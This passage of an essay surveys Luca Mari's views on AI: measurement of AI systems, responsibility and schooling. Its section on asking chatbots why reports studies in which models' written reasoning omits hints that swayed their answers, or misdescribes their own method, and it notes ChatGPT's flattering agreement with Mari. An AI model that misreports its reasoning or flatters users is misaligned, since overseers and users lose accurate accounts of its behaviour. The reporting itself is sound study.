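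The training procedure is itself a program, so the Alan strategy still relies on Ada's. Older expert systems are harder to classify. They chain rules such as "if symptom A, do test B" to reach conclusions that nobody wrote in advance, so in 2023 Mari and colleagues counted them as AI rather than ordinary programmed software. In *Learning Machines and measurement-related issues*, Giordani, Mari and Wilson (2024) classified them as "programmed systems". The later classification is simpler to teach, but it hides the fact that software could surprise people long before machine learning.

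By 2025 Mari was placing most emphasis on training. In an interview with Mancino (2025), in *L’intelligenza artificiale ci obbliga a ripensare chi siamo*, he said that GPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all use the same architecture, the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. He attributed their differences to the data, aims and ethical criteria of their training, and compared them to identical twins, only one of whom gets a good education.

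The comparison assumes what it is meant to show, since any difference between identical twins must come from something other than their genes. Models that share the Transformer design can still differ in size and in many details. Architecture also matters a good deal in explaining why chatbots appeared when they did, because the Transformer replaced the recurrent networks that people had used for translation. Mari's claim is more persuasive as advice to users, who will learn more about a chatbot's behaviour by asking how its makers trained it than by hearing that it is "a neural network".

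### Conversations and columns

On his website Mari publishes conversations with ChatGPT, which he labels "non-edited". The topics range from problem solving to one of his own books. In *About mistakes and biases of chatbots* (Mari, 2023), a conversation from August 2023, he asks whether chatbots have traded reliability for creativity, and ChatGPT agrees that they have. He then brings up the claim that biases come entirely from the training data. ChatGPT adds other possible sources, including the objective that the trainers set. In one example, a child told to pick the reddest apples may choose rotten ones, and a better instruction would also mention bruises. Near the end Mari raises the idea that nobody can ask chatbots to be "more just" than the society that produces them.

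ChatGPT also distinguishes mistakes, which are often random, from biases, which go consistently in one direction. This resembles the distinction in metrology between random and systematic error, though Mari doesn't make the comparison in the conversation. The distinction is a useful start, but a mistake can be systematic without involving prejudice, as when a chatbot always gives the same wrong capital for France.

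The transcripts are good teaching material because readers can see how an experienced user narrows a question and asks for examples. They are weak evidence about chatbots because ChatGPT praises or accepts nearly everything Mari proposes, and it generates statements about its own design the same way it generates any other text.

His newspaper work began in earnest the same year, mostly with Francesco Bertolotti, a colleague at LIUC. Bertolotti's *Non-scientific articles* lists twelve pieces they wrote together for the financial daily *Il Sole 24 Ore* between 2023 and 2025, two of them also with Giordani. Many cover topics in the news, such as Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the copyright disputes, and MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting chatbots to outside tools and data. Their columns for the magazine *Varese Focus* include practical advice for companies and two pieces on morality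 and responsibility. In 2025 *Il Sole 24 Ore* also ran five articles on chatbots and learning that Mari recommends in his slides.

*Tutto_Misure* published a more technical treatment for metrologists. After both a dialogue with a chatbot about metrology and the two analytical articles of 2023 and 2024, Mari, Giordani and Petri began a three-part course. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers machine learning, then neural networks, then systems such as ChatGPT.

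### Asking a chatbot why

Mari's claim that it makes little sense to ask why a network gave an answer fitted badly with the rest of the January interview, in which he also called explainable AI an open problem. Research has since shown that the claim was too strong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. They replaced it with the corresponding pattern for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The experiment supports a causal explanation of the model's answer. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it requires specialists with access to the model. Ordinary users in 2023 had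 no comparable way to find out why a model gave an answer.

Later Mari seemed to go to the other extreme. In *Artificial intelligence between responsibility, creativity, ethics and Plato*, a report on a book presentation in Trento, Bellasio quotes him as saying that chatbots now "choose logical paths" and follow the old advice to think before speaking. The next sentence, that they can explain how they reached an answer, is outside the quotation marks and may be the reporter's wording. Newer "reasoning" models do write out intermediate steps before they answer.

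Those steps can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic also differed from its method. It added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when they asked how it had done so, it described the school method of carrying the one.

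At the end of Mari (2023), in *About problem solving*, ChatGPT guesses that Mari is Italian, and he asks how it could tell. Its answer cites his phrase "Nice instead", which resembles a use of the Italian *invece*, and his use of articles. It doesn't mention that he had earlier asked for an email to students who might be "Spanish or Italian native speakers". The transcript doesn't show which clue led to the guess, but a reader who relied on ChatGPT's explanation would overlook the email request.

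Written reasoning still has some value. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. So it is reasonable to treat a chatbot's explanation as a clue and check the answer by other means. Mari's brain scan also looks less absurd, because if a person's stated reasons were often wrong, a good enough scan would be better evidence.

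### Measuring AI

If explanations are unreliable, people need other ways to judge a chatbot, and Mari could draw on his own discipline, measurement science, for these. In *Un’analisi preliminare della metrologia dell’intelligenza artificiale*, Mari and Bertolotti (2024) distinguish measuring *with* AI from measuring AI itself, and focus on the second. They cite the European Parliament's text of the AI Act, under which the European Commission is to work with metrology authorities to encourage measurement methods for AI.

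They first ask whether people can measure AI systems, since software is information and nobody *measures* how many divisors a number has. They answer that a program running on particular hardware has empirical behaviour, and that a trained system's behaviour depends on so many factors that one may treat it as an empirical phenomenon. The first reason is better, because finding the billionth digit of π is also complicated but is still calculation.

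What they want to measure is quality, in the sense of fitness for purpose, and they divide systems into three classes by comparing them with students. Mari still used the scheme in Mari's Milan talk of January 2026:

| Class of system | Example | Equivalent in school | State of the measurement problem, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and numerical predictors | Spam filter | Multiple-choice test | Solved or well known |
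| Generative, single question and answer | Translation | Essay | Partly solved, hard |
| Conversational | Chatbot | Oral exam | Unsolved, very hard |

For the first class, the evaluator knows the right answers and can count errors, but a single figure can mislead. If 50 of 1,000 emails are spam, a filter that lets everything through is 95 per cent accurate but catches no spam, so evaluators also count each type of error separately. Results can also be unreliable if the training examples don't represent the population or if conditions change after training.

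A text may have several good translations. BLEU, a standard method, scores a machine's translation by its similarity to a professional's, which serves as the "true value". A translation that used different but equally good words would score lower.

In a conversation each question may depend on the previous answers, so no two examinations are quite the same. It is also unclear what the measurand is, since correctness, depth and organisation could all count. Standard benchmarks avoid the difficulty by asking single questions, and developers may train their models to do well on them. Mari and Bertolotti therefore see some sense in Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models and choose the answer they prefer. The site turned these choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A wins is

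P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the same curve as in the Rasch model for reading tests, but in different units. One logit is about 174 Elo points, and a model that far ahead should win about 73 per cent of the time. The comparison is not in the article, but the ratings, like the reading scale, have no outside standard and only place models relative to one another. Users may also prefer an answer because it is longer or more flattering.

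In January 2026 Mari said he knew of no benchmark specifically for tasks that depend on context, but Zheng and colleagues had presented one, MT-Bench, in 2023, in the same paper as Chatbot Arena. It has 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. So some shared criteria exist even for conversations, although these had only two turns. Mari also worries that developers train chatbots partly on human judgments of good and bad replies, which he considers unavoidably ideological. This worry is harder to answer, because metrologists have no special authority to say which ideology is appropriate.

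The 2024 Berkeley workshop added an analogy between training and calibration. The training examples correspond to measurement standards, their labels to known reference values, and a prediction to a measurement result. The analogy helps explain why bad examples produce bad systems. But a laboratory that calibrates a thermometer at two temperatures can trust its readings between them because the physics is well understood, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a chatbot will answer questions that weren't among its training examples.

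### A panel of simulated experts

Mari has also used chatbots as a research tool. In a Delphi study, a facilitator sends experts several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and shares the results with them after each round. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) replaced both the experts and the facilitator with copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave each simulated expert a random nationality, education, type of experience and specialism.

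Bertolotti and Mari wrote the first open questions by hand. The facilitator turned the answers into statements that the experts rated from 1 to 5, and used the average ratings to write new open questions. A filter removed questions that were too similar, to stop them from multiplying. The process stopped after five rounds, whether or not the panel agreed. They ran it twelve times, three for each combination of panel size (5 or 15 experts) and number of responses (two settings).

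Geopolitical tension and collaboration came up in all twelve runs, economic inequality in eleven, and regulation and technological innovation in ten each. Privacy and psychological effects appeared in only two. The panels predicted that countries would favour self-sufficiency and that incompatible technical standards could follow. Their more unusual ideas included "AI embassies" to mediate disputes and "AI refugees", talented people who move to places with better technology.

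The agreement between runs is weak evidence that the results are right, because all the simulated experts were the same model, with the same training data, and every run began from the same questions. Twelve readings from one thermometer can likewise agree closely and all be wrong. Bertolotti and Mari acknowledge the model's biases, outdated knowledge and sensitivity to starting conditions, and they don't claim that it matches human experts. They argue that simulated panellists avoid the bandwagon effect, in which people follow stronger personalities, but panellists with identical training can agree without influencing one another. The obvious next test is to put the same questions to a human panel.

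## Responsibility, education and the difference between people and chatbots

Nobody could hold the simulated experts in that Delphi study responsible for a bad forecast, so anyone misled by one would have to complain to Bertolotti and Mari, who ran the study. Mari expects this difference between people and chatbots to outlast most of the others, and it is the theme of the first of his two popular books on AI.

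### Two books

Il Sole 24 Ore published Mari's *L'intelligenza artificiale di Dostoevskij* ("Dostoevsky's artificial intelligence") in 2024, with contributions from Bertolotti, the philosopher Alessandro Giordani and Daniele Bellasio, the newspaper's deputy editor. In its description of the book, VareseNews' *"L'intelligenza artificiale di Dostoevskij" alla Liuc di Castellanza* (2024) compares the arrival of generative AI to meeting aliens that people built themselves. The book requires no mathematics and is about how readers can live sensibly with such systems.

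At the book's launch, Mari said that being free is a commitment and that nobody can delegate the resulting responsibility to "artificial things" (VareseNews, *L’intelligenza artificiale ci fa oscillare tra paura e speranza*, 2024). In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor claims that people find freedom a burden and long to give it up. The book's title therefore suits Mari's argument, whether or not he had that chapter in mind.

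Mari wrote the second book, *L'Intelligenza Artificiale di Platone* (2025), with Giordani, and Bellasio again collaborated. It is about whether a chatbot's capacity for dialogue undermines the traditional description of humans as the beings that think. According to VareseNews' *Nell'auditorium Liuc "L'intelligenza artificiale di Platone"* (2025), Mari and Giordani aim to help readers think critically about this and do not promise definitive answers. They start from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to wisdom, and the king fears that people will stop using their memories. Fabio Scalese explains in his review, Fundación Pablo VI's *L'intelligenza artificiale di Platone*, that they continue the story 2,400 years later, with a chatbot as the gift. The king now has more to worry about, because people can hand over some of their thinking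 as well as their memory.

### What "il coso" leaves open

Mari calls a chatbot *il coso* as a reminder that it is not a person, and he thinks children need that reminder most. In July 2025 he told his audience that adults may find the distinction trivial, but that young people no longer take the difference between living and artificial things for granted and form their identities partly through contact with the *cosi*. He doesn't always keep to the distinction himself, and at the 2024 launch he called ChatGPT a good colleague for brainstorming.

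Despite the nickname, Mari leaves open whether a chatbot understands anything. VareseNews reports that in the July talk he declined to call an exchange with ChatGPT a real conversation because "we don't know whether it understands" or has intentions. In his slides for a Milan conference, *Some introductory ideas for the panel “AI”* (Mari, 2023), he takes up the objection that a chatbot can't think because it is only a mathematical process. He replies that by the same reasoning a brain is only an electrochemical process, so people should be "either always or never reductionist". This is a good answer to the objection, but it gives no reason to believe that chatbots do think, since some chemical processes, such as digestion, involve no thought.

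The same slides contain a bolder hypothesis, that chatbots are now showing people that they are not unique in their cognitive abilities, just as Copernicus showed them that they are not at the centre of the cosmos and Darwin that they have no separate biological origin. Giordani sounded less impressed at the book launch. He had hoped that ChatGPT would show him unfamiliar patterns of thought, but its answers hadn't surprised him.

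By October 2025 Mari was telling lawyers that he found it uninteresting whether machines "think", and that what counts is their behaviour. That is a natural view for a metrologist, but it makes his case about responsibility harder to argue. In VareseNews' account of the 2024 launch, which is partly in the reporter's words, the case rests on the claim that artificial things can't understand or will anything, and on the long-held principle in criminal law that people without that capacity are not answerable for a crime. Someone who says that nobody knows whether a chatbot understands can't also rely on its not understanding, so Mari needed another starting point.

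### The argument from a finite life

He had one by October 2025. The slides by Mari for a talk on AI and learning set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People, unlike artificial entities, are alive, so their resources are limited.
2. Because their resources are limited, people are, or should be, responsible for them.
3. People can make artificial entities autonomous, but these entities remain morally irresponsible.
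4. It will matter less and less whether a person or an artificial entity did something, and more and more who is responsible for it.

Limited resources alone don't distinguish people from computers, since a data centre can run short of electricity or memory. Mari probably means something narrower, because in July he had also said that people age, are unique and can't be cloned. A student never gets back a wasted year, but an operator can restart a chatbot tomorrow from exactly the same state. The relevant kind of scarcity, then, is one that matters to whoever suffers it. But whether anything matters to a chatbot is close to the question that Mari leaves open.

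The move from limits to responsibility is weaker. A finite life isn't enough to make a creature responsible, since cats also age and die, and nobody holds them responsible for how they spend their time. It doesn't seem necessary either, since a person who never aged would still owe an apology for breaking a promise. The argument also shifts from people's responsibility for their own time to their responsibility for what they do to others.

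It works better as an explanation of why people have the idea of responsibility. Mari said in July that they developed it in order to live together and to live their finite lives well, which is plausible. But this doesn't settle who can be responsible, and for that he still needs something like the legal test of understanding and choice. Cappellini (2019) observes that criminal law seems originally designed for humans, because only they can really choose to harm others for their own ends, but legislators can extend the law beyond that original design.

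La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *L'intelligenza artificiale non diventi mai una persona giuridica*, a hostile opinion piece, describes a proposal to give sufficiently autonomous AI systems legal personality. Companies aren't alive, but they already sign contracts, own property and defend lawsuits. The piece also cites a medieval precedent, in which the saint owned the convent because the monks had taken a vow of poverty.

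Mari can accept all of this, since his claim is about moral responsibility and a legal person may be only a convenient way to organise debts. He would find it harder to answer the philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1979 that companies are also moral agents, because they have procedures for reaching decisions and can act on reasons that belong to no single employee. If French is right, something need not be alive to be morally responsible. The best reply is that a company acts through people who can feel shame, change the procedures or go to prison. A chatbot has no such people inside it, and the people Mari wants to hold responsible are those at the firm that trained it and the office that uses it.

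### When nobody could have predicted the result

Mari's conclusion assumes there is always somebody to hold responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines there may not be. People normally blame a machine's manufacturer or operator if they could have foreseen and controlled what it did. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, perhaps neither could, and blaming them would be unfair. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". Mari's explanation of machine learning makes the problem more pressing, because he stresses that nobody writes the behaviour of a trained system.

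His remark about freedom at the 2024 launch suggests an answer, although he didn't offer it as a reply to Matthias. Putting an unpredictable system to work is a free choice. An owner who lets a dog off the lead can't predict whom it will bite, but is still responsible if it bites someone. This reasoning covers careless use, but it works less well for a developer who tested a system thoroughly and was then surprised by a failure no one had imagined. The law can still make that developer pay compensation, and perhaps should, but that doesn't show the developer did anything wrong.

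An engineer's answer comes from Carcaterra, of Sapienza University in Rome, in Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report from August 2026. Autonomous systems may be hard to predict in detail, he says, but they pursue goals within limits that humans define. His example is a rescue helicopter taking a doctor to an injured person. A faster route closer to the mountain improves the patient's chances and increases the danger to the doctor. Carcaterra's autopilot maximises the probability of saving both:

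P(both) = P(doctor arrives safely) × P(patient survives, if the doctor arrives)

Suppose the fast route gives the doctor a 0.97 probability of arriving safely and the patient a 0.80 probability of then surviving, while the slow route gives 0.99 and 0.70. The chance of both is 0.776 on the fast route and 0.693 on the slow one, so the autopilot takes the fast route. If the designers had forbidden any risk to the doctor above 2 per cent, it would have taken the slow one. Radiocor quotes Mari as saying that mathematics can't establish which values to protect, and that society and its institutions have to choose.

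Here it is easy to identify who should be held responsible, because somebody wrote the rule down. It is harder with a chatbot, because its developers choose the training goal but not the individual replies, and its users choose what to ask. Carcaterra wants rules that spread responsibility along the whole chain of production. An interviewee in the *ChatGPT essay series* from LUMSA, a university in Rome, would hold engineers responsible for the system's logical correctness and divide responsibility for the content between users and others. Mari's principle rules out holding the chatbot itself responsible, but it mostly doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among people.

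### Lawyers, journalists and OpenAI's Model Spec

Courts have begun to apply the principle. In September 2025 a court in Turin penalised a lawyer who had filed a badly made AI-generated document. VareseNews' *Non serve nascondersi* (2025) covers a conference at LIUC where Elena Falletti, who teaches AI and law at the university, described the case. Another speaker, Fiorenzo Festi, explained that Italy's new AI law allows judges to use AI for organisational support and legal research but reserves decisions for the judges.

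Mari opened that conference by warning that the current legal definition of AI is so broad that it could end up covering "any software". He said the expression "machine learning" would be much better. That term would be clearer, but it would exclude some systems. A bank that refuses a loan using rules its staff wrote by hand can treat an applicant just as badly as one that uses a trained network. The term also fits poorly with his advice to the same audience to look at behaviour, because it describes how developers obtained the behaviour and not what it is.

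Journalists had raised a different difficulty a year earlier at a festival in Varese, which VareseNews' *L’intelligenza artificiale in redazione* (2024) describes. Mari told them that where "truth" comes to mean whichever opinion prevails, journalism must increasingly mediate complexity and inform people correctly. Luca Tremolada of *Il Sole 24 Ore* wanted each article to state how much of the work AI had done, in something like the leaflet in a box of medicine. Michela Colamussi, of the publisher Monrif, wanted this too, because publishers have to answer for what they print and so need to know how it was produced. If Mari is right that the maker of a text will matter less and less, such a leaflet should become unnecessary, but Colamussi's reason shows that a text's origin remains useful evidence even for someone who cares only about responsibility.

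Mari discusses developers by way of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. He says it contains ethical as well as technical instructions, and that building a machine is no longer enough because people also have to ask what they are teaching it. A published specification helps with this, since critics can dispute its rules and testers can check a model's replies against them. But it only describes how the developer intends a model to behave, and the model may not follow it.

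In 2024 Mari and Bertolotti also wrote a column, listed by Bertolotti, on the choice between closed and open systems. That choice affects who should be responsible for a system. The owner of a closed model controls every copy, but anyone can download an open one and retrain it, and its developer may then have little control over what it does.

### Chatbots at school

Schoolwork is the clearest exception to the idea that authorship is losing importance. An essay on Dante is worth assigning only if the pupil does the thinking, because the teacher doesn't need the essay itself. A pupil who submits a chatbot's essay has learned little, even if they take full responsibility for it.

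In his October 2025 slides, Mari tells teachers that banning chatbots is ineffective and that reliable detection of whether and how pupils have used them is wishful thinking. He recommends guidelines for good use, with four aims in order of difficulty: using chatbots well, teaching others to use them well, teaching well with them, and helping people learn well with them. Official guidance has moved in the same direction. Tecnica della Scuola (2025) reports that Italy's education ministry published a decree on 1 September 2025 with guidelines for introducing AI in schools. CPT Trevano, a technical school in Italian-speaking Switzerland, says in its guidance that a strict ban is neither sensible nor feasible, "especially" for work at home.

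That qualification matters because a teacher can enforce a ban during a supervised exam. Chatbots have made unsupervised homework less reliable as evidence of what a pupil can do. Mari told Mancino in July 2025 that setting homework to be done without tools makes less and less sense, and admitted that nobody had yet worked out the right strategies.

Mari's one practical suggestion is that pupils should work with chatbots in groups rather than one to one. ChatGPT can then be a "laboratory companion" rather than a personal homework-writer. Pupils in a group have to agree on what to ask and whether to believe the answer, so they practise judging it. However, as with other group work, one pupil may do everything while the others watch.

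The suggestion is based on self-determination theory, a psychological theory that people need competence, relationships and autonomy to develop well. Mari thinks chatbots can strengthen or damage all three. In his view, people may benefit from using them to exercise their skills, but will become dependent and perhaps "more stupid" if they delegate every mental effort.

Mari and Giordani discuss that last possibility at length in the Plato book. According to Fundación Pablo VI, they distinguish stupidity from ignorance. Mechanical looms left most people unable to weave by hand, and calculators took over routine arithmetic, but neither made people stupid, and quick calculation helped science. Chatbots differ because they perform tasks that require intelligence, so people who systematically delegate such tasks could lose the ability to think them through. Their remedy is to remember that people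 use their minds partly because it is satisfying, not just to pass exams or find work. Mari developed the point for schools with Susanna Sancassani, of the Politecnico di Milano, in an article that Tridente summarises in *Gli effetti dei chatbot sull'apprendimento*. *Intelligenza artificiale e formazione* (Mari, Bertolotti and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticises teaching that aims only to pass on content and skill in using tools.

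The idea that effort is satisfying is an attractive answer for pupils who already enjoy learning. In his slides, Mari imagines a harder case, a pupil who has the equivalent of a team of Nobel laureates on call all year and sees no reason to make the effort. That answer may not help this pupil much. Mari also wants schools to stop being places of purely professional training and become "schools of life", partly because technical knowledge goes out of date so quickly. Families who count on school to get their children a job may need persuading.

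### Evidence on learning

Mari thinks the effect of chatbots depends on how people use them, and he expects harm when people delegate to them, a claim researchers can test. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did so with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils, in a study published in 2025. During maths practice, some pupils had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some had only their books. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hinting version by 127 per cent. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books, while those with the hinting version did about as well as the book group. The harm came from delegation, as Mari would predict, and the hinting version prevented it but produced no lasting gain.

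Mari also asks teachers who know about Bloom's "2 sigma problem" what role they think is left for them. In 1984 the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor, who also took regular tests and corrected their mistakes, finished about two standard deviations above pupils in an ordinary class. The problem was that schools couldn't afford a tutor for every pupil, and a chatbot might seem to solve it.

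Later researchers found much smaller effects. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the differences look like this:

| Source | Effect of human tutoring (standard deviations) | Share of the comparison group that the average tutored pupil outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, 1984 | 2.0 | 98% |
| VanLehn's review, 2011 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan's review of 96 randomised trials, 2020 | 0.37 | 64% |

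These figures come from different kinds of pupils, tests and tutoring, so they aren't repeated measurements of one quantity. Still, Bloom's result is a poor guide to what a typical tutor achieves, let alone a chatbot. That is limited comfort for teachers, because VanLehn also found that the better tutoring programs, years before ChatGPT, had an effect of about 0.76, almost the same as human tutors. Those programs guided pupils through a problem step by step, which a general chatbot does only if somebody designs or asks it to.

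### Inequality and larger risks

If the benefit depends on motivation and good guidance, pupils who already have both will probably gain most, as Mari and Giordani say themselves. They warn mainly that technology could again amplify differences between people, a danger they consider "much more likely" than the "radically dystopian" one in which artificial intelligences subjugate people and make everyone stupid. Scalese, who agrees with most of the book, would have liked more on this inequality and on surveillance and social control.

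The passage compares two dangers without estimating how likely either is, and it is the closest thing to a view on catastrophic risk in Mari's published remarks. His October 2023 slides link to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published three days earlier, in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned of large-scale harm and a loss of human control. Mari called the subject "timely" and took no position on the warning. A short search found no statement by him on pausing AI development or on whether the EU's AI Act is a good law, but this is not evidence of a view either way.
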